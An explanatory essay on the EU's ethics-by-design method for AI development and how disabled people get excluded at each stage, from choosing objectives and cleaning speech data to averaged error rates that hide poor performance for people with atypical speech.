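# Ethics by Design in AI Development and the Representation of Disabled People in Design Teams

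## What ethics by design, exclusion bias and representation mean

Ethics by design is a method for developing AI systems in which a team translates ethical principles, such as privacy and fairness, into requirements and tasks. The team carries out these tasks while it builds the system instead of reviewing the finished product. The fullest version dates from 2021 and is meant for researchers who apply for European Union funding. One of its requirements is that people with different abilities should be able to use the system. However, few of the engineers who would carry out the tasks are disabled, and a team may well finish its work without speaking to a disabled user. Following the method may therefore not be enough to keep a team from excluding disabled people.

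Disabled people have documented many of the barriers they meet, and standards bodies have turned much of that knowledge into accessibility guidelines. A sighted engineer can learn from a checklist, without a blind colleague, that a button needs a text label so that a screen reader (software that reads a screen aloud) can announce it. But a checklist covers only what somebody has already thought of, and the person using it has to notice when an item applies. AI systems also fail in newer ways, which nobody may have documented yet.

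Dainow and Brey (2021), in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, advise teams to bring in outside stakeholders, meaning people who use a system or feel its effects, when they set its objectives. A team that consults nobody has therefore skipped part of the procedure. But it could still claim, with some justification, to practise ethics by design, because all of the guidance is voluntary and it recommends consultation only "whenever possible and relevant".

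### Where the method comes from

The phrase "ethics by design" probably generalises "privacy by design", the practice of building data protection into a product from the start. An app that gathers personal data and passes it on without consent violates privacy almost regardless of how people use it, so the time to prevent the harm is when somebody decides what the app will collect. Engineers reason the same way about security and safety. Ethics by design extends that reasoning to a broader set of values.

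Researchers used "ethics by design" in at least two senses in 2018. In *Ethics by Design*, Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) used it for methods and algorithms that would let an autonomous agent reason about the ethics of its own decisions, and for ways to guarantee that its behaviour stays within moral bounds. They also asked whether anyone should build such an agent. Mathieu d'Aquin and colleagues (2018) applied the phrase to how people conduct AI research. They proposed some guiding principles and the requirements for a method that AI research projects could follow, but not the method itself. European guidance later used the phrase in d'Aquin's sense.

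Ethics by design entered politics on 12 February 2019, when the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. Members called for any AI model deployed to have "ethics by design", but they did not spell out what a developer would have to do. The demand comes at the end of a passage about research funding. Elsewhere in the resolution, members urged caution about a comprehensive AI law and asked for an ethical charter that companies should follow.

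Two EU-funded research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, developed the missing procedure between 2019 and 2021. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design*, a recommendation to the European Commission's research funders, gives the motive: researchers in EU programmes knew too little about the ethical issues of AI and had little guidance, so the EU risked funding projects that damage human rights. SHERPA wanted guidelines that specify who should do what, and how. It drafted a set for developers and users, which SIENNA developed further. SIENNA (2021) listed its ethics by design guidance among a package of proposals in July 2021. In October, *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Jansen, Henschke and colleagues, 2021) described the approach and ways of teaching it.

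The text by Dainow and Brey followed on 25 November 2021. A European Commission department requested it, but according to its disclaimer it is not official EU guidance, and applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, need not follow it. It sets out six principles, from respect for human agency to accountability, and assigns tasks to each stage of development. *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024), from the European AI ethics initiative AI4People, takes the same approach but explicitly adds regulatory requirements and the monitoring of a system.

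The method's developers believed that engineers seldom have training in ethical analysis and would therefore benefit more from ready-made tasks than from being asked to philosophise. The developers also cited the lack of diversity in engineering as one reason AI systems run into ethical problems. The tasks are therefore partly a substitute for colleagues the team does not have.

Dainow and Brey divide the building of an AI system into six stages. Suppose a company wants a robot that fetches things around the house on spoken request. It first specifies objectives, meaning what the robot is for and what it should be able to do. It then specifies requirements, which include staff, deadlines and a first risk assessment as well as technical needs. In high-level design, it decides on the overall architecture. Next it collects, checks and cleans data, here recordings of speech. It builds the robot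 during detailed design and development, and finally tests and evaluates it. Real projects return to earlier stages, and the work continues after release, as the company learns how the robot behaves in people's homes.

### Exclusion bias

Exclusion bias is systematic error or loss of service that arises because a system's makers left a group out of its goals, data, tests or interface. Suppose a team is building a household robot that responds to voice commands. Dainow and Brey sensibly advise including a spoken "emergency stop" in such systems. But if the team adds no button, people who cannot speak, or whose speech the robot fails to recognise, have no way to stop it. The team would have excluded them from a safety feature without ill will, even though it followed the advice.

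Dainow and Brey warn in general terms that an AI system can restrict people's autonomy merely by not allowing for human variety, which they blame more on ignorance of other people's lives than on malice. They also want interfaces to work equally well for users with different abilities, so a careful team might notice the missing button at a later stage if anyone thinks of a user who does not speak.

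Prejudice in the data is a different fault, although the two often occur together. Dainow and Brey ask for separate checks that the data accounts for diversity, including disability, and that it contains no stereotyping assumptions about the people in it. A firm might, for example, train a tool to screen job applicants on the records of its past employees. If none of them was deaf, the tool has no examples to draw on when a deaf person applies, and more varied records would help. If the records do include deaf employees, but with low ratings from managers who disliked working with them, more records of the same kind would only repeat the prejudice. That prejudice may also be why a firm has no records of deaf employees. Data checks alone are not enough, since no dataset caused the problem with the robot without a button.

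Ableism, the habit of treating non-disabled bodies and minds as the norm to the disadvantage of disabled people, can produce both faults. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) describes ableism in AI development as often unconscious. Engineers make assumptions that seem like common sense, so they never examine them.

Exclusion bias is also broader than a lack of accessibility. Accessibility concerns whether people with different abilities can use a system, with aids such as screen readers if needed, but many people affected by an AI system never use it. The website of the firm that screens applicants might work perfectly with a screen reader while the tool behind it marks down anyone with career gaps caused by illness.

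Averages hide exclusion bias well. If a speech recogniser gets 96% of words right for most people but only 40% for the 2% of users with a particular speech impairment, its overall score is still about 95%. Disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group, would expose the gap, but only if the team thought to recruit people with the impairment and record who they were.

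### What disability is, and how many people it concerns

What a team needs to know depends on how it defines disability. In the medical model, disability is a deficit in the person that medicine should treat or compensate for. In the social model, which the British scholar Mike Oliver set out in the 1980s, disability arises from barriers in a person's surroundings, such as steps that keep a wheelchair user from entering a building.

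Newman-Griffis and colleagues trace how this choice carries over into software. They sketched AI tools for shared decision-making in healthcare and for reviewing evidence for government benefits, and varied the definition of disability behind each. The tools could draw on the same medical records and still look for different things. A tool would look for conditions and impairments under the medical model, functional limitations and environmental barriers under the social model, and the support a person needs under the relational model of the scholar Alison Kafer. These were thought experiments, and nobody built the tools or measured their decisions, so they show that a definition can steer a design but not how often it does.

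The choice of model also affects who is seen as having the knowledge a design team lacks. A doctor can supply most of that knowledge if disability is a deficit, but if disability comes from barriers, the experts are the people who face them, and a team without such people will find it harder to learn what it does not know. But the social model has limits, since no change to a building or website removes chronic pain. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Disability* (2023) falls between the two models. It describes disability as the result of an interaction between health conditions, such as dementia, blindness or spinal cord injury, and environmental and personal factors.

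The WHO estimates that 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, live with a significant disability. This count excludes people with milder impairments, who may still struggle with a badly designed system. The figure describes 2021, and the WHO was still using it in December 2026, when it released a first global standard on disability inclusion for health workers, as Bajeli-Datt reported in *WHO issues standards for care workers for inclusion of differently abled* (2026). The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations Disability Inclusion Strategy 2.0 (2026-2030)* (2026) gives the figures as "more than" 1.3 billion and "over" 16%. The number is rising because of ageing, non-communicable diseases, conflict and disasters.

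A single figure for so many people can mislead. The examples in the WHO's *Disability and health* include cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and depression, which have little in common from an engineer's point of view. Spoken instructions can help a blind user but not a deaf one. Sex, age, ethnicity and income also shape how people experience disability. Newman-Griffis and colleagues criticise developers who seek the views of arbitrary "disabled" users as though any of them could speak for the rest.

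### Being on the team, taking part and supplying data

The design team is everyone with a say in what a system is for, how it is built and when it is released. Representation is the share of disabled people among the employees, researchers and decision-makers who make a system. Participation is any involvement of disabled people from outside the team, and the influence it gives them varies widely.

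A woman with a speech impairment could take part in developing the household robot in several ways. She might record a few hundred sentences for the training data, or try a prototype and report that it misunderstood her. In co-design, a stronger form of participation, she would help decide what the company builds, including whether the robot should depend on speech at all. As a member of the design team, she would also be in the meeting where the company decides whether to release a robot that still misunderstands her, and she could argue against it. Participation that looks like consultation but has no influence on decisions is tokenism. Newman-Griffis and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, argue that much of what developers call participation amounts to outside feedback, with disabled people trying out the ideas of designers who are almost always non-disabled.

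Including disabled people on the team also has limits. A disabled engineer may have little authority and has firsthand experience of only some kinds of disability. If companies drew their staff at random from a population in which 16% of people are disabled, about 42% of five-person teams and 17% of ten-person teams would have no disabled member. For a condition that affects one person in a hundred, about 90% of ten-person teams would include nobody who has it. Disability is less common among people of working age than among older people, so even more teams would have no disabled member, and the actual representation of disabled people in AI is low. Even a company that hired fairly would therefore have to rely to some extent on written procedures or on people outside the team.

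The opening question is too broad to test, but it contains three narrower questions that evidence can address. One is whether the procedure calls for disabled people's knowledge at all, which a close reading can largely answer. Dainow and Brey, for instance, include disability among the characteristics that data should reflect, but when they ask for diverse stakeholders, they list gender, age and ethnicity, followed by "etc."

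The cleanest way to test whether a team's composition changes what it produces would be to give the same task to teams with and without disabled members and compare how well the results work for disabled users. Without such a test, a good product from a mixed team is weak evidence that its composition mattered, because a company that hires disabled engineers may also spend more on accessibility.

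It is hard to tell whether participation changes outcomes, because the teams that consult disabled people may be the ones that already cared about including them. Participants may also leave a workshop satisfied even though the design hasn't changed, so the relevant outcome is a feature, dataset or release decision that would have been different without them.

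## How ethics by design turns principles into development tasks

A team that follows ethics by design starts from six general values and turns them into concrete tasks, such as adding captions or keeping a log. To do this, someone has to decide what each value means for the system. The wording of the tasks and who carries them out determine whether the team has to draw on disabled people's knowledge.

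### From six values to 63 tasks

Respect for human agency covers people's autonomy, dignity and freedom. Privacy and data governance covers the protection and quality of data. Well-being, including that of society and the environment, mainly means not causing harm. Transparency means that the people a system affects can find out what it is for and how it works. Accountability and oversight means that humans can control the system and answer for what it does. Fairness means that nobody should gain or lose undeservedly, and Dainow and Brey include both unbiased data and accessibility under it.

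An organisation applies these values in five steps. In the first, assessment, it compares the system's objectives with the values and reconsiders any objective that violates one. In instantiation, it turns the values into characteristics that this particular system should have. In mapping, it turns those characteristics into procedures and actions, such as a formal check for bias before anyone uses a dataset. In application, it works out where each action belongs in its own development process, since some teams plan a whole project in advance and others build and revise in short cycles. In implementation, which is most of the work, it carries out the actions.

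The principle of transparency requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A team building a chatbot adds this to its list of requirements. At the design stage, the team checks that no part of the system could pass for a human. It then builds a notice and finally tests whether users have understood it. The team can do all this without discussing the ethics of deception, but, as Dainow and Brey point out, it needs to know that some people have never heard the word "chatbot".

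The guidance contains 63 numbered tasks, spread unevenly over the six phases of development.

| Phase | Tasks | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | 2 | Developers, an AI ethicist if available, outside stakeholders |
| Specification of requirements | 5 | Developers, an ethicist if available for the risk assessment, outside stakeholders |
| High-level design | 21 | Developers |
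| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Developers, with advice from a data protection officer |
| Detailed design and development | 21 | Developers and engineers |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Developers, preferably with stakeholders and users |

Two-thirds of the tasks therefore fall in the two design phases, where developers do almost all the work. Outsiders can report problems at several points, but only one numbered task involves consulting them before the team has decided what to build.

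The guidance lets each organisation decide who checks that the tasks get done. Dainow and Brey recommend a plan that names the people responsible, and a governance model with the authority to enforce decisions. A large organisation might have a dedicated department, with compliance officers in the developer teams. In a small one, a senior developer could do the job part-time. That is realistic for a start-up, but the senior developer can overlook the same problems as the engineers whose work they check.

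### What a project must do and what it may do

The guidance is voluntary, but Dainow and Brey distinguish between what a project "MUST" do and what it "should" do. Research proposals MUST specify how the team will ensure that data about people represents the target population and reflects its diversity, or is sufficiently neutral. The wording on accessibility is softer. Systems "should" be usable by people with different abilities "whenever relevant", and proposals "are encouraged to explain how this will be achieved". A researcher could therefore leave accessibility out of a proposal without breaking a rule of the guidance, but could not leave out representative data.

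The same difference appears across the development phases. In high-level design, accessibility is an unnumbered addition after the 21 numbered tasks. The team may examine whether it has designed one version of the interface for everybody. If so, the team "may need" to modify the design or "prepare a formal justification for it". The only numbered task devoted to accessibility comes in detailed design, when the architecture is already in place. Dainow and Brey also tell teams to assume all data is biased, skewed or incomplete until proven otherwise, but they do not tell them to assume that an interface excludes someone.

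Other parts of the guidance are stricter. An AI system MUST NOT harm the interests of "relevant groups", and it MUST take all end-users and stakeholders into account. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that a recruitment tool that rejects people for their stammer breaches both rules. But a team can apply the rules only if it recognises people who stammer as a relevant group and realises that the tool harms them.

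Dainow and Brey name disability in two places. Their definition of fairness includes it among the aspects of identity that must not become grounds for discrimination, and it appears again in the task of checking that data reflects diversity, which applies only "to the extent possible". The "etc." in their list of stakeholders could cover disabled people, and a careful reader would apply the longer list from the definition of fairness. They also say the team should include the "major stakeholder groups" that the system will affect, which could disadvantage disabled people, because any one kind of impairment may concern few users.

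The composition of the team gets even less attention. Dainow and Brey write that policies promoting diversity, including diverse teams, can support fairness. But this idea does not appear in the list of fairness requirements or in any of the 63 tasks. Several tasks involve training a project's existing developers, but none addresses whom to recruit.

An annex contains a checklist for assessing a system's objectives. The team either ticks "yes" or explains in the "no" column how it will reduce the risk. One item is whether people with different abilities can use the system. The checklist doesn't cover whether the team has asked any of them, so an engineer could tick "yes" in good faith after reading accessibility guidelines.

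### One requirement through six phases

Suppose a company wants a tool to screen job applicants. Applicants record spoken answers to five questions at home, software transcribes the recordings, a model scores the transcripts and the way the applicants speak, and a recruiter invites the highest scorers. The company has decided that the tool should work for people of different abilities. Nobody on the team has a speech, hearing or cognitive disability.

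When the team specifies its objectives, it has to consider whether the tool could put anyone at an unfair disadvantage, even unintentionally. An objective such as "rank applicants by the quality of their spoken answers" could do this without the team noticing, unless someone knows that fluent speech and clear thinking are separate. Cerebral palsy can slur a person's speech without affecting their reasoning, some people with a stammer need much longer to finish a sentence, and many deaf people sign. Someone also has to ask whether the job involves much speaking. If it doesn't, the company could rank answers given in any form, and that change is easiest to make at this stage.

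The team must also decide who its end-users are, because Dainow and Brey's accessibility requirement refers to end-users. A team that regards recruiters as the users, and applicants as people the tool processes, could build an accessible dashboard for recruiters and believe it had met the requirement.

The team then sets the requirements, which might include 90 seconds per answer, a single attempt, and a speech recogniser bought from another company. It has to check these choices against the ethical requirements and, ideally, carry out a risk assessment. Whoever does the assessment needs to know that a time limit affects people who stammer and people who need longer to take in a question, for instance after a brain injury. They also need to suspect that a recogniser that works well on average may fail for some speakers. They might then propose typed answers as an alternative. They need further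 knowledge to see that this will not help much if applicants have to declare a disability to get it, since many will fear that the recruiter will hold it against them. Dainow and Brey advise scaling the assessment to the severity of the risks, but a team that does not know about these barriers will probably rate the risk as low and assess it lightly.

In high-level design, the team decides how the recorder, the recogniser, the scoring model and the recruiter's screen fit together. The team needs to know how a small error in one part can affect the others. For example, if the recorder stops after four seconds of silence, it may cut off an applicant who stammers and gets stuck on a word, and the model then gives the half-finished transcript a low score. If the applicant asks why, the system can accurately report that the answer was incomplete. The tasks in this phase include providing explanations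 to the people affected and a way for humans to override decisions. But an override would help this applicant only if the recruiter looked at low-scoring applicants, played the recording and recognised the stammer. The team also needs to know that many deaf applicants need captions for spoken questions, and that some people with cognitive disabilities will lose track of a question with three parts.

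The guidance is most explicit about the data phase, since the team has to look for disability in its data. Counting disabled people is not enough, because a dataset could match their share of the population and still contain only wheelchair users and people with diabetes, whose speech is usually typical. Dainow and Brey warn against using data from one demographic group to represent another without good reason, and a team could sensibly apply this warning to different impairments. To do so, it has to know which conditions alter speech and that two people with the same diagnosis may sound different. It should also know that routine data cleaning can remove recordings of atypical speech as faulty.

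Privacy requirements complicate testing for bias against disabled people. Because the team should collect only the personal data it needs, it may conclude that it must not ask about disability at all. Dainow and Brey warn that teams should never use data minimisation to hide bias, but they do not explain how to reconcile the two demands. The team would have to work out, for example, whether volunteers could record test data separately from real applications.

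During detailed design, the team builds the interface and checks the scoring model for bias. Published accessibility guidelines cover much of the interface, including captions, labelled buttons and adjustable time limits, but not how a model scores a long pause. To check for bias, Dainow and Brey suggest counterfactual evaluation, which means changing one characteristic of a case and seeing whether the decision changes. In a written application, the team can replace a man's name with a woman's, but speech has no such field to edit. The team would need the same answer from speakers with and without an impairment, and would have to know that a person may stammer differently when reading a script than in an interview.

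Testing is the last phase, and Dainow and Brey "highly" recommend involving stakeholders in it. The team should ask them whether the tool accounts for their needs, and it should treat an ethical failure as seriously as a bug. It must know whom to invite and how to make the sessions accessible, perhaps with a sign language interpreter or questions in plain language. The tool may pass if the team invites only colleagues. If the team skipped the earlier consultation but invites a deaf applicant now, it may find that the objective it set at the start was wrong.

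### Set tasks and barriers nobody has thought of

The team in this example needs knowledge about disability in all six phases, but published accessibility guidelines supply most of that knowledge in only one. This matters for the method's preference for set tasks over open deliberation, which is plausible for recurring problems because a task in the project plan does not depend on an ethicist being present. For example, a team with captions on its task list will probably add them.

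The method's developers have answered three criticisms, including that they chose the values in advance. They reply that international bodies broadly agree on these values and that an organisation can add others. This dispute matters little for disabled people, since fairness and accessibility are already on the list. The difficulty is working out what a particular system must do to meet them.

Critics have also objected that the method leaves too little room for discovering new issues, and this objection comes closest to the problem of barriers nobody has thought of. The method's creators distinguish "routine" issues, such as the privacy of personal data, from "special" issues peculiar to a project. They use set tasks for routine issues and recommend an early impact assessment for special ones, preferably by an ethicist working with the project's developers. They add that consulting stakeholders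 also involves reflection and that their list of tasks is not definitive.

This reply works if somebody in the assessment knows about the barrier or knows how to look for it. The recorder that stops after four seconds is not a routine issue, because no task mentions it, and it becomes a special issue only when someone notices it. An ethicist may be better than an engineer at asking who could lose out, but ethics training does not teach how a silence detector responds to a stammer. Rees and Müller (2022), in *All that glitters is not gold*, compared AI principles from Google, the UK government, the EU and the engineering association IEEE. They raised the same difficulty about promises to minimise unintended harm, since developers cannot reduce harms they are unaware of. Of the safeguards the developers cite, only consultation reliably brings in people with different experience, and it is the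 one a busy team can most easily leave out.

Predefined tasks can still help a team find problems it hadn't anticipated. Checking the interface for a one-size-fits-all approach is open-ended, and an engineer who takes it seriously might go through the recorder's settings one by one and ask whom each could exclude. Dainow and Brey also want channels for complaints after release, because a system often harms people nobody expected it to affect. The company could learn about the recorder through such a channel, but only after rejecting some applicants, who would have to guess that the recorder was the reason.

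The remaining criticism is that the method is too cumbersome. The developers answer that a project can take several person-years, so even half a percent of that time could be weeks or months. That seems optimistic, because a person-year has about 220 working days, and half a percent of that is roughly one day. A project of five person-years would have five or six days for ethics, or about 40 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. Some tasks won't apply, and many overlap with work the team would do anyway. But 40 minutes is not enough to recruit people with speech impairments and listen to them, so a team with this little time would probably rely on what its members already know.

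### How other methods treat stakeholders

Value-sensitive design, which the American researcher Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, makes the study of people part of the method. Designers move back and forth between considering whose interests and which values are at stake (conceptual work), studying the people concerned (empirical work), and examining how features of the technology support or hinder those values (technical work). They consider both the people who use a system and those it affects indirectly, so designers of a hiring tool would find it hard to overlook job applicants just because recruiters are the users. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, credit the approach with more than 200 case studies but criticise it for lacking a process that companies could follow consistently. Two companies could therefore both say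 they practise value-sensitive design even if one had much less contact with disabled people than the other.

IEEE 7000 is an attempt to supply such a process. IEEE approved the standard in June 2021, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and Till Winkler a member, so they describe it as insiders. Brandt Dainow also belonged to the group, but the method he wrote with Brey starts from six values, while IEEE 7000 starts from questions. A project team and representatives of its stakeholders ask which human, social, economic or other values the system would affect if many people used it, what it would do to those people's character in the long run, and which principles the team members consider important enough to preserve. A "Value Lead", who knows some ethics and some engineering, guides the discussion.

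The team then groups the answers around core values and translates them into requirements. For the interview tool, a deaf applicant might say that she wants recruiters to judge her ideas. The core value could be equal opportunity, which includes the freedom to choose how to answer. The team would then write a requirement that applicants can speak, sign or type without giving a reason. Meeting it would take technical features, such as a text box that feeds the same scoring model, and organisational measures, such as a recruiter or interpreter who can assess signed answers. A register links each feature to the value it serves, so that anyone can later trace why the team built it or left it out.

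Spiekermann and Winkler report a small comparison that supports starting without a list of values. Students in Vienna analysed a system that tracked the location of older customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and identified privacy as the main issue. Another group read no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, and found that helpfulness, such as getting staff to come quickly, mattered most. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that lists can "prime" a team. However, the groups differed in both the list and the visit, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The visit was also limited, since the students could meet only customers who were able to get to the shop and into it.

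The standard is less firm about involving stakeholders than Spiekermann and Winkler suggest. They say organisations must meet certain conditions, including readiness to involve a wide group of stakeholders. In the published standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the same conditions are examples of policies that make the standard easier to apply, and they appear in an introduction that is formally not part of it. The abstract refers to communication with "selected stakeholders". An organisation that selects no disabled people may still go through the whole process. Even if it selects one disabled person, a barrier that only they mention could drop out when values are grouped, because core values are those that participants bring up repeatedly. The team then completes each group using law and philosophical literature, which might bring the barrier back in.

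Spiekermann and Winkler also cite case studies in which the method uncovered ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. For a telemedicine start-up, students of innovation management used the method to identify 54 possible violations of values and 63 positive effects. This suggests that structured questions help non-experts think of more harms, which is useful for a team without disabled members. But it does not show whether the students missed harms that a patient with a speech impairment would have noticed. Spiekermann and Winkler had already named actively involving external stakeholders as one of the method's challenges in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020).

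The AI4People report of 2024 adopts the three questions from IEEE 7000 and adds more detailed advice on finding stakeholders. It recommends sorting them as direct or indirect, internal or external, and vulnerable or expert. Vulnerable stakeholders are people whom a system affects greatly but who have little influence over it, such as children, the elderly and "people with protected characteristics", a legal phrase that generally includes disabled people. The team then talks with stakeholders during its preliminary impact assessment, before it designs the system in detail.

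AI4People's own example does not quite follow this advice. For a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, it lists eight stakeholders, including the applicant, the applicant's family, the loan officer and the credit bureau. Disabled people appear only in the description of the eighth, a human rights organisation that protects them and other disadvantaged groups, which the report classifies as "indirect, external". But a disabled person who applies for a loan is a direct stakeholder. A team that copied the list might contact the organisation, which could know a lot about many impairments, and never talk to a disabled applicant.

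The checklist at the end of the report has a similar gap. Its 15 questions cover whether the team has identified the stakeholders but not whether it has spoken to them, although the dialogue is a step in the process. AI4People addresses a practical obstacle that Dainow and Brey leave out, the cost of taking part. It recommends to EU institutions that marginalised groups receive funding and pay for taking part, and public credit for their contributions. People who give up a day's work to test an interview tool have costs, and a project that has not budgeted for those costs will find it easier to leave these people out.

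### Use of the method since 2021

In October 2021, Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that there were few cases of ethics by design in use. They expected it would need training courses and would have to spread beyond EU-funded research to gain acceptance. Two courses SHERPA held that month drew 70 of the 140 people who had registered.

The European Commission does not appear to have revised the 2021 guidance. The text is still at version 1.0, and its privacy section contains two passages that look like leftover reviewers' comments, one about whether to add requirements on data trusts. The Commission did update its separate guidelines on generative AI in research on 8 May 2026. According to *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines on responsible use* (2026), that revision was limited and technical, and it concerns how researchers use generative AI, whereas the 2021 text is mainly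 about how they build AI systems.

No one seems to have published a comparison of systems built with and without ethics by design, for disabled users or anyone else. Recent work has concentrated on teaching. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a training framework in which participants play AI engineers on a pilot project in a European city and make choices about routing, passengers' preferences, remote assistance and safety. They identify the ethical issues, trace them to design decisions, choose technical and organisational measures, and justify their choices. They practise finding problems as well as fixing them, but in a case someone else has written. The exercise does not measure whether an engineer with this training would notice a recorder that cuts off a person with a stammer.

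## How disabled people get excluded at each stage of building an AI system

The interview recorder that cuts off people who stammer excludes them through one setting, its limit on silence. Exclusion bias can also enter before anyone writes code, when a team decides what counts as success, or long after release. The stage at which it enters affects who could notice the fault. Some faults appear in a test report, but others show up only when people give up halfway through an application, and the company may never hear from them.

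### Choosing the problem

A team first decides what its system should achieve and what information is relevant. Newman-Griffis and colleagues break this decision into the system's scope, the data it analyses, how people use its output, and its operational definition, meaning the calculation that turns data into output. In one of their examples, software gathers evidence for officials who decide on benefits for wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries. The designers' model of disability determines which evidence the software looks for.

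An applicant might have a well-documented injury but be unable to take a job because the only bus to it has no ramp. Software built on the medical model of disability would identify the injury but miss the lack of an accessible bus. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal this omission, because the testers would compare the output with the list of impairments the software was supposed to find.

Dalal, Teodoro and Rivas Velarde (2026), in *The promise and peril of AI for disability health equity*, describe the same problem in rehabilitation. An algorithm may define success as walking again and ignore whether the patient can return to work, school or community life. Such an algorithm would count a woman who returns to her old job in a wheelchair as a failure. Most of the health applications they reviewed represent disability through medical or functional indicators such as mobility. However, they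 chose studies for relevance rather than trying to collect all of them, so the true proportion could differ.

*Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) offers advice for this stage, based on a 2018 workshop of 40 disability advocates, disabled people, researchers and practitioners. It suggests asking whether disabled people have historically faced discrimination in the field, as they have in employment and housing. It also recommends that teams define "outlier" individuals at the start, meaning people whose data may look very different from the average, and include them in the team. For a speech recogniser, this could be someone who stutters, and for a medical tool that uses height, a person of short stature. The question about past discrimination fits easily on a checklist, but listing the outliers takes more knowledge, especially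 when the system uses less obvious measures. One example in the paper is the ratio of days worked to days lived, which is lower for anyone who has spent years in and out of hospital.

### Collecting, cleaning and labelling data

Developers tend to collect the data that is easiest to get. OpenAI trained Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on about 680,000 hours of speech. According to *DARS* (2026), a paper on improving Whisper, almost all of that speech was typical, and the model does much worse on dysarthric speech. Dysarthria, a motor speech disorder that can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke, often makes speech slurred or slow.

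For years, researchers who wanted to improve recognition of dysarthric speech had little data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Training Approach for Whisper to Enhance Long Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, note that older collections held mostly isolated words, commands and a limited number of sentences from a few speakers. A recogniser trained on them could learn a command such as "lights on", but probably not longer speech, such as a person with dysarthria telling a story. The Speech Accessibility Project has since released a large and more diverse collection in English.

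Surveys and official records have similar gaps. Dalal and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,297 datasets from 133 low- and middle-income countries, which found that fewer than a third of the datasets included questions about disability. Large datasets also tend to underrepresent people who live in institutions or group homes. Combining sources can exclude more people. Trewin and colleagues point out that if a team merges photographs with fingerprints, anybody without fingers may drop out of the merged set. Newman-Griffis and colleagues note that if a government records kerb ramps and stairs only around the homes of people who already receive disability benefits, it will lack that information for every new applicant.

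If a dataset records people's impairments, a team can find out who is missing by counting. Exclusion during data cleaning is harder to detect because cleaning removes the evidence. Engineers delete unusual records as noise or measurement errors, but a record may be unusual because the person is disabled. *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, warns that projects collecting data from paid workers or volunteers can also unfairly reject disabled people's contributions over minor mistakes or strict time limits.

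Even researchers who study disability have to discard data. For *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) started with 3,154 recordings and kept 732. They wanted to test connected speech, so they removed everything shorter than three words, including "yes", "no" and "stop". They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to short commands. The choice was reasonable for their purpose, but if the makers of a household robot reused the 732 recordings, they would have no examples of "stop" spoken on its own as a command.

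In the same study, a speech service returned no text at all in 14 cases, always for people with severe dysarthria. Alsayegh and Masood counted each case as 100% wrong. Deleting them as technical glitches would have removed some of the worst failures from the results.

Labelling, in which people attach the "right answer" to each record, can present an opinion as fact. Newman-Griffis and colleagues give the example of physiotherapy records in which a clinician has sorted patients by how intensive a treatment would benefit them. A model trained on those labels reproduces the clinicians' expectations, including any that were too low. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes the risk that a hiring system will mistake an autistic applicant's lack of eye contact for a lack of confidence. If raters had labelled the training videos that way, the system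 would be working correctly by its makers' standards.

Comparing several raters' labels helps somewhat. In *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025), three researchers labelled ableist remarks in the same 20 dialogues. Their agreement was only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They learned from the disagreement that their definitions were unclear, and after discussing their differences and labelling two more batches, they reached 0.71. But if three raters all believe that honest people make eye contact, they will agree from the start, and their shared bias will look like good labelling.

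### How a good average hides a bad result

Suppose a company tests a speech recogniser on 10,000 people who each read the same number of words. All the numbers in this example are invented. One percent of the speakers, 100 people, have atypical speech. The company measures word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. It is 40% for the 100 people and 5% for everyone else:

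0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.35%

The recogniser passes the company's release limit, an average error rate of 6%. This limit could hardly have protected the 100 people, because the average would have been only 5.95% even if the recogniser had got every one of their words wrong. With an error rate of 40%, people with atypical speech would have to make up almost 3% of the speakers before the average reached 6%.

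If an engineer deletes the 100 recordings because they are hard to transcribe, the average error rate falls to 5%, and the test report shows an improvement although the recogniser is the same. If the engineer also deletes similar recordings from the training data, the recogniser may become worse for these speakers while its score improves.

Updates can have the same effect without anyone deleting anything. If a new version lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.6% for most people but raises it from 40% to 60% for the 100, the overall error rate still falls to about 5.15%. Trewin and colleagues recommend continued checks after release for this reason.

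Word error rate also gives every word error the same weight. Alsayegh and Masood point out that mistaking "medication" for "medicine" counts as much as mistaking it for "celebration". The people who rely most on a system may be the least able to catch such errors. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, note that a profoundly deaf person has to trust automatic captions because they can't compare them with the sound.

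### Why separate scores are hard to get

Disaggregated evaluation would reveal the 40%, but it is harder for disability than for sex or age, partly because a random sample may include few people with a particular disability. Dysarthria affects an estimated 170 people in 100,000, according to Alsayegh and Masood, so a random sample of 10,000 speakers would contain about 17 people with the condition. Their speech could range from slightly slurred to unintelligible.

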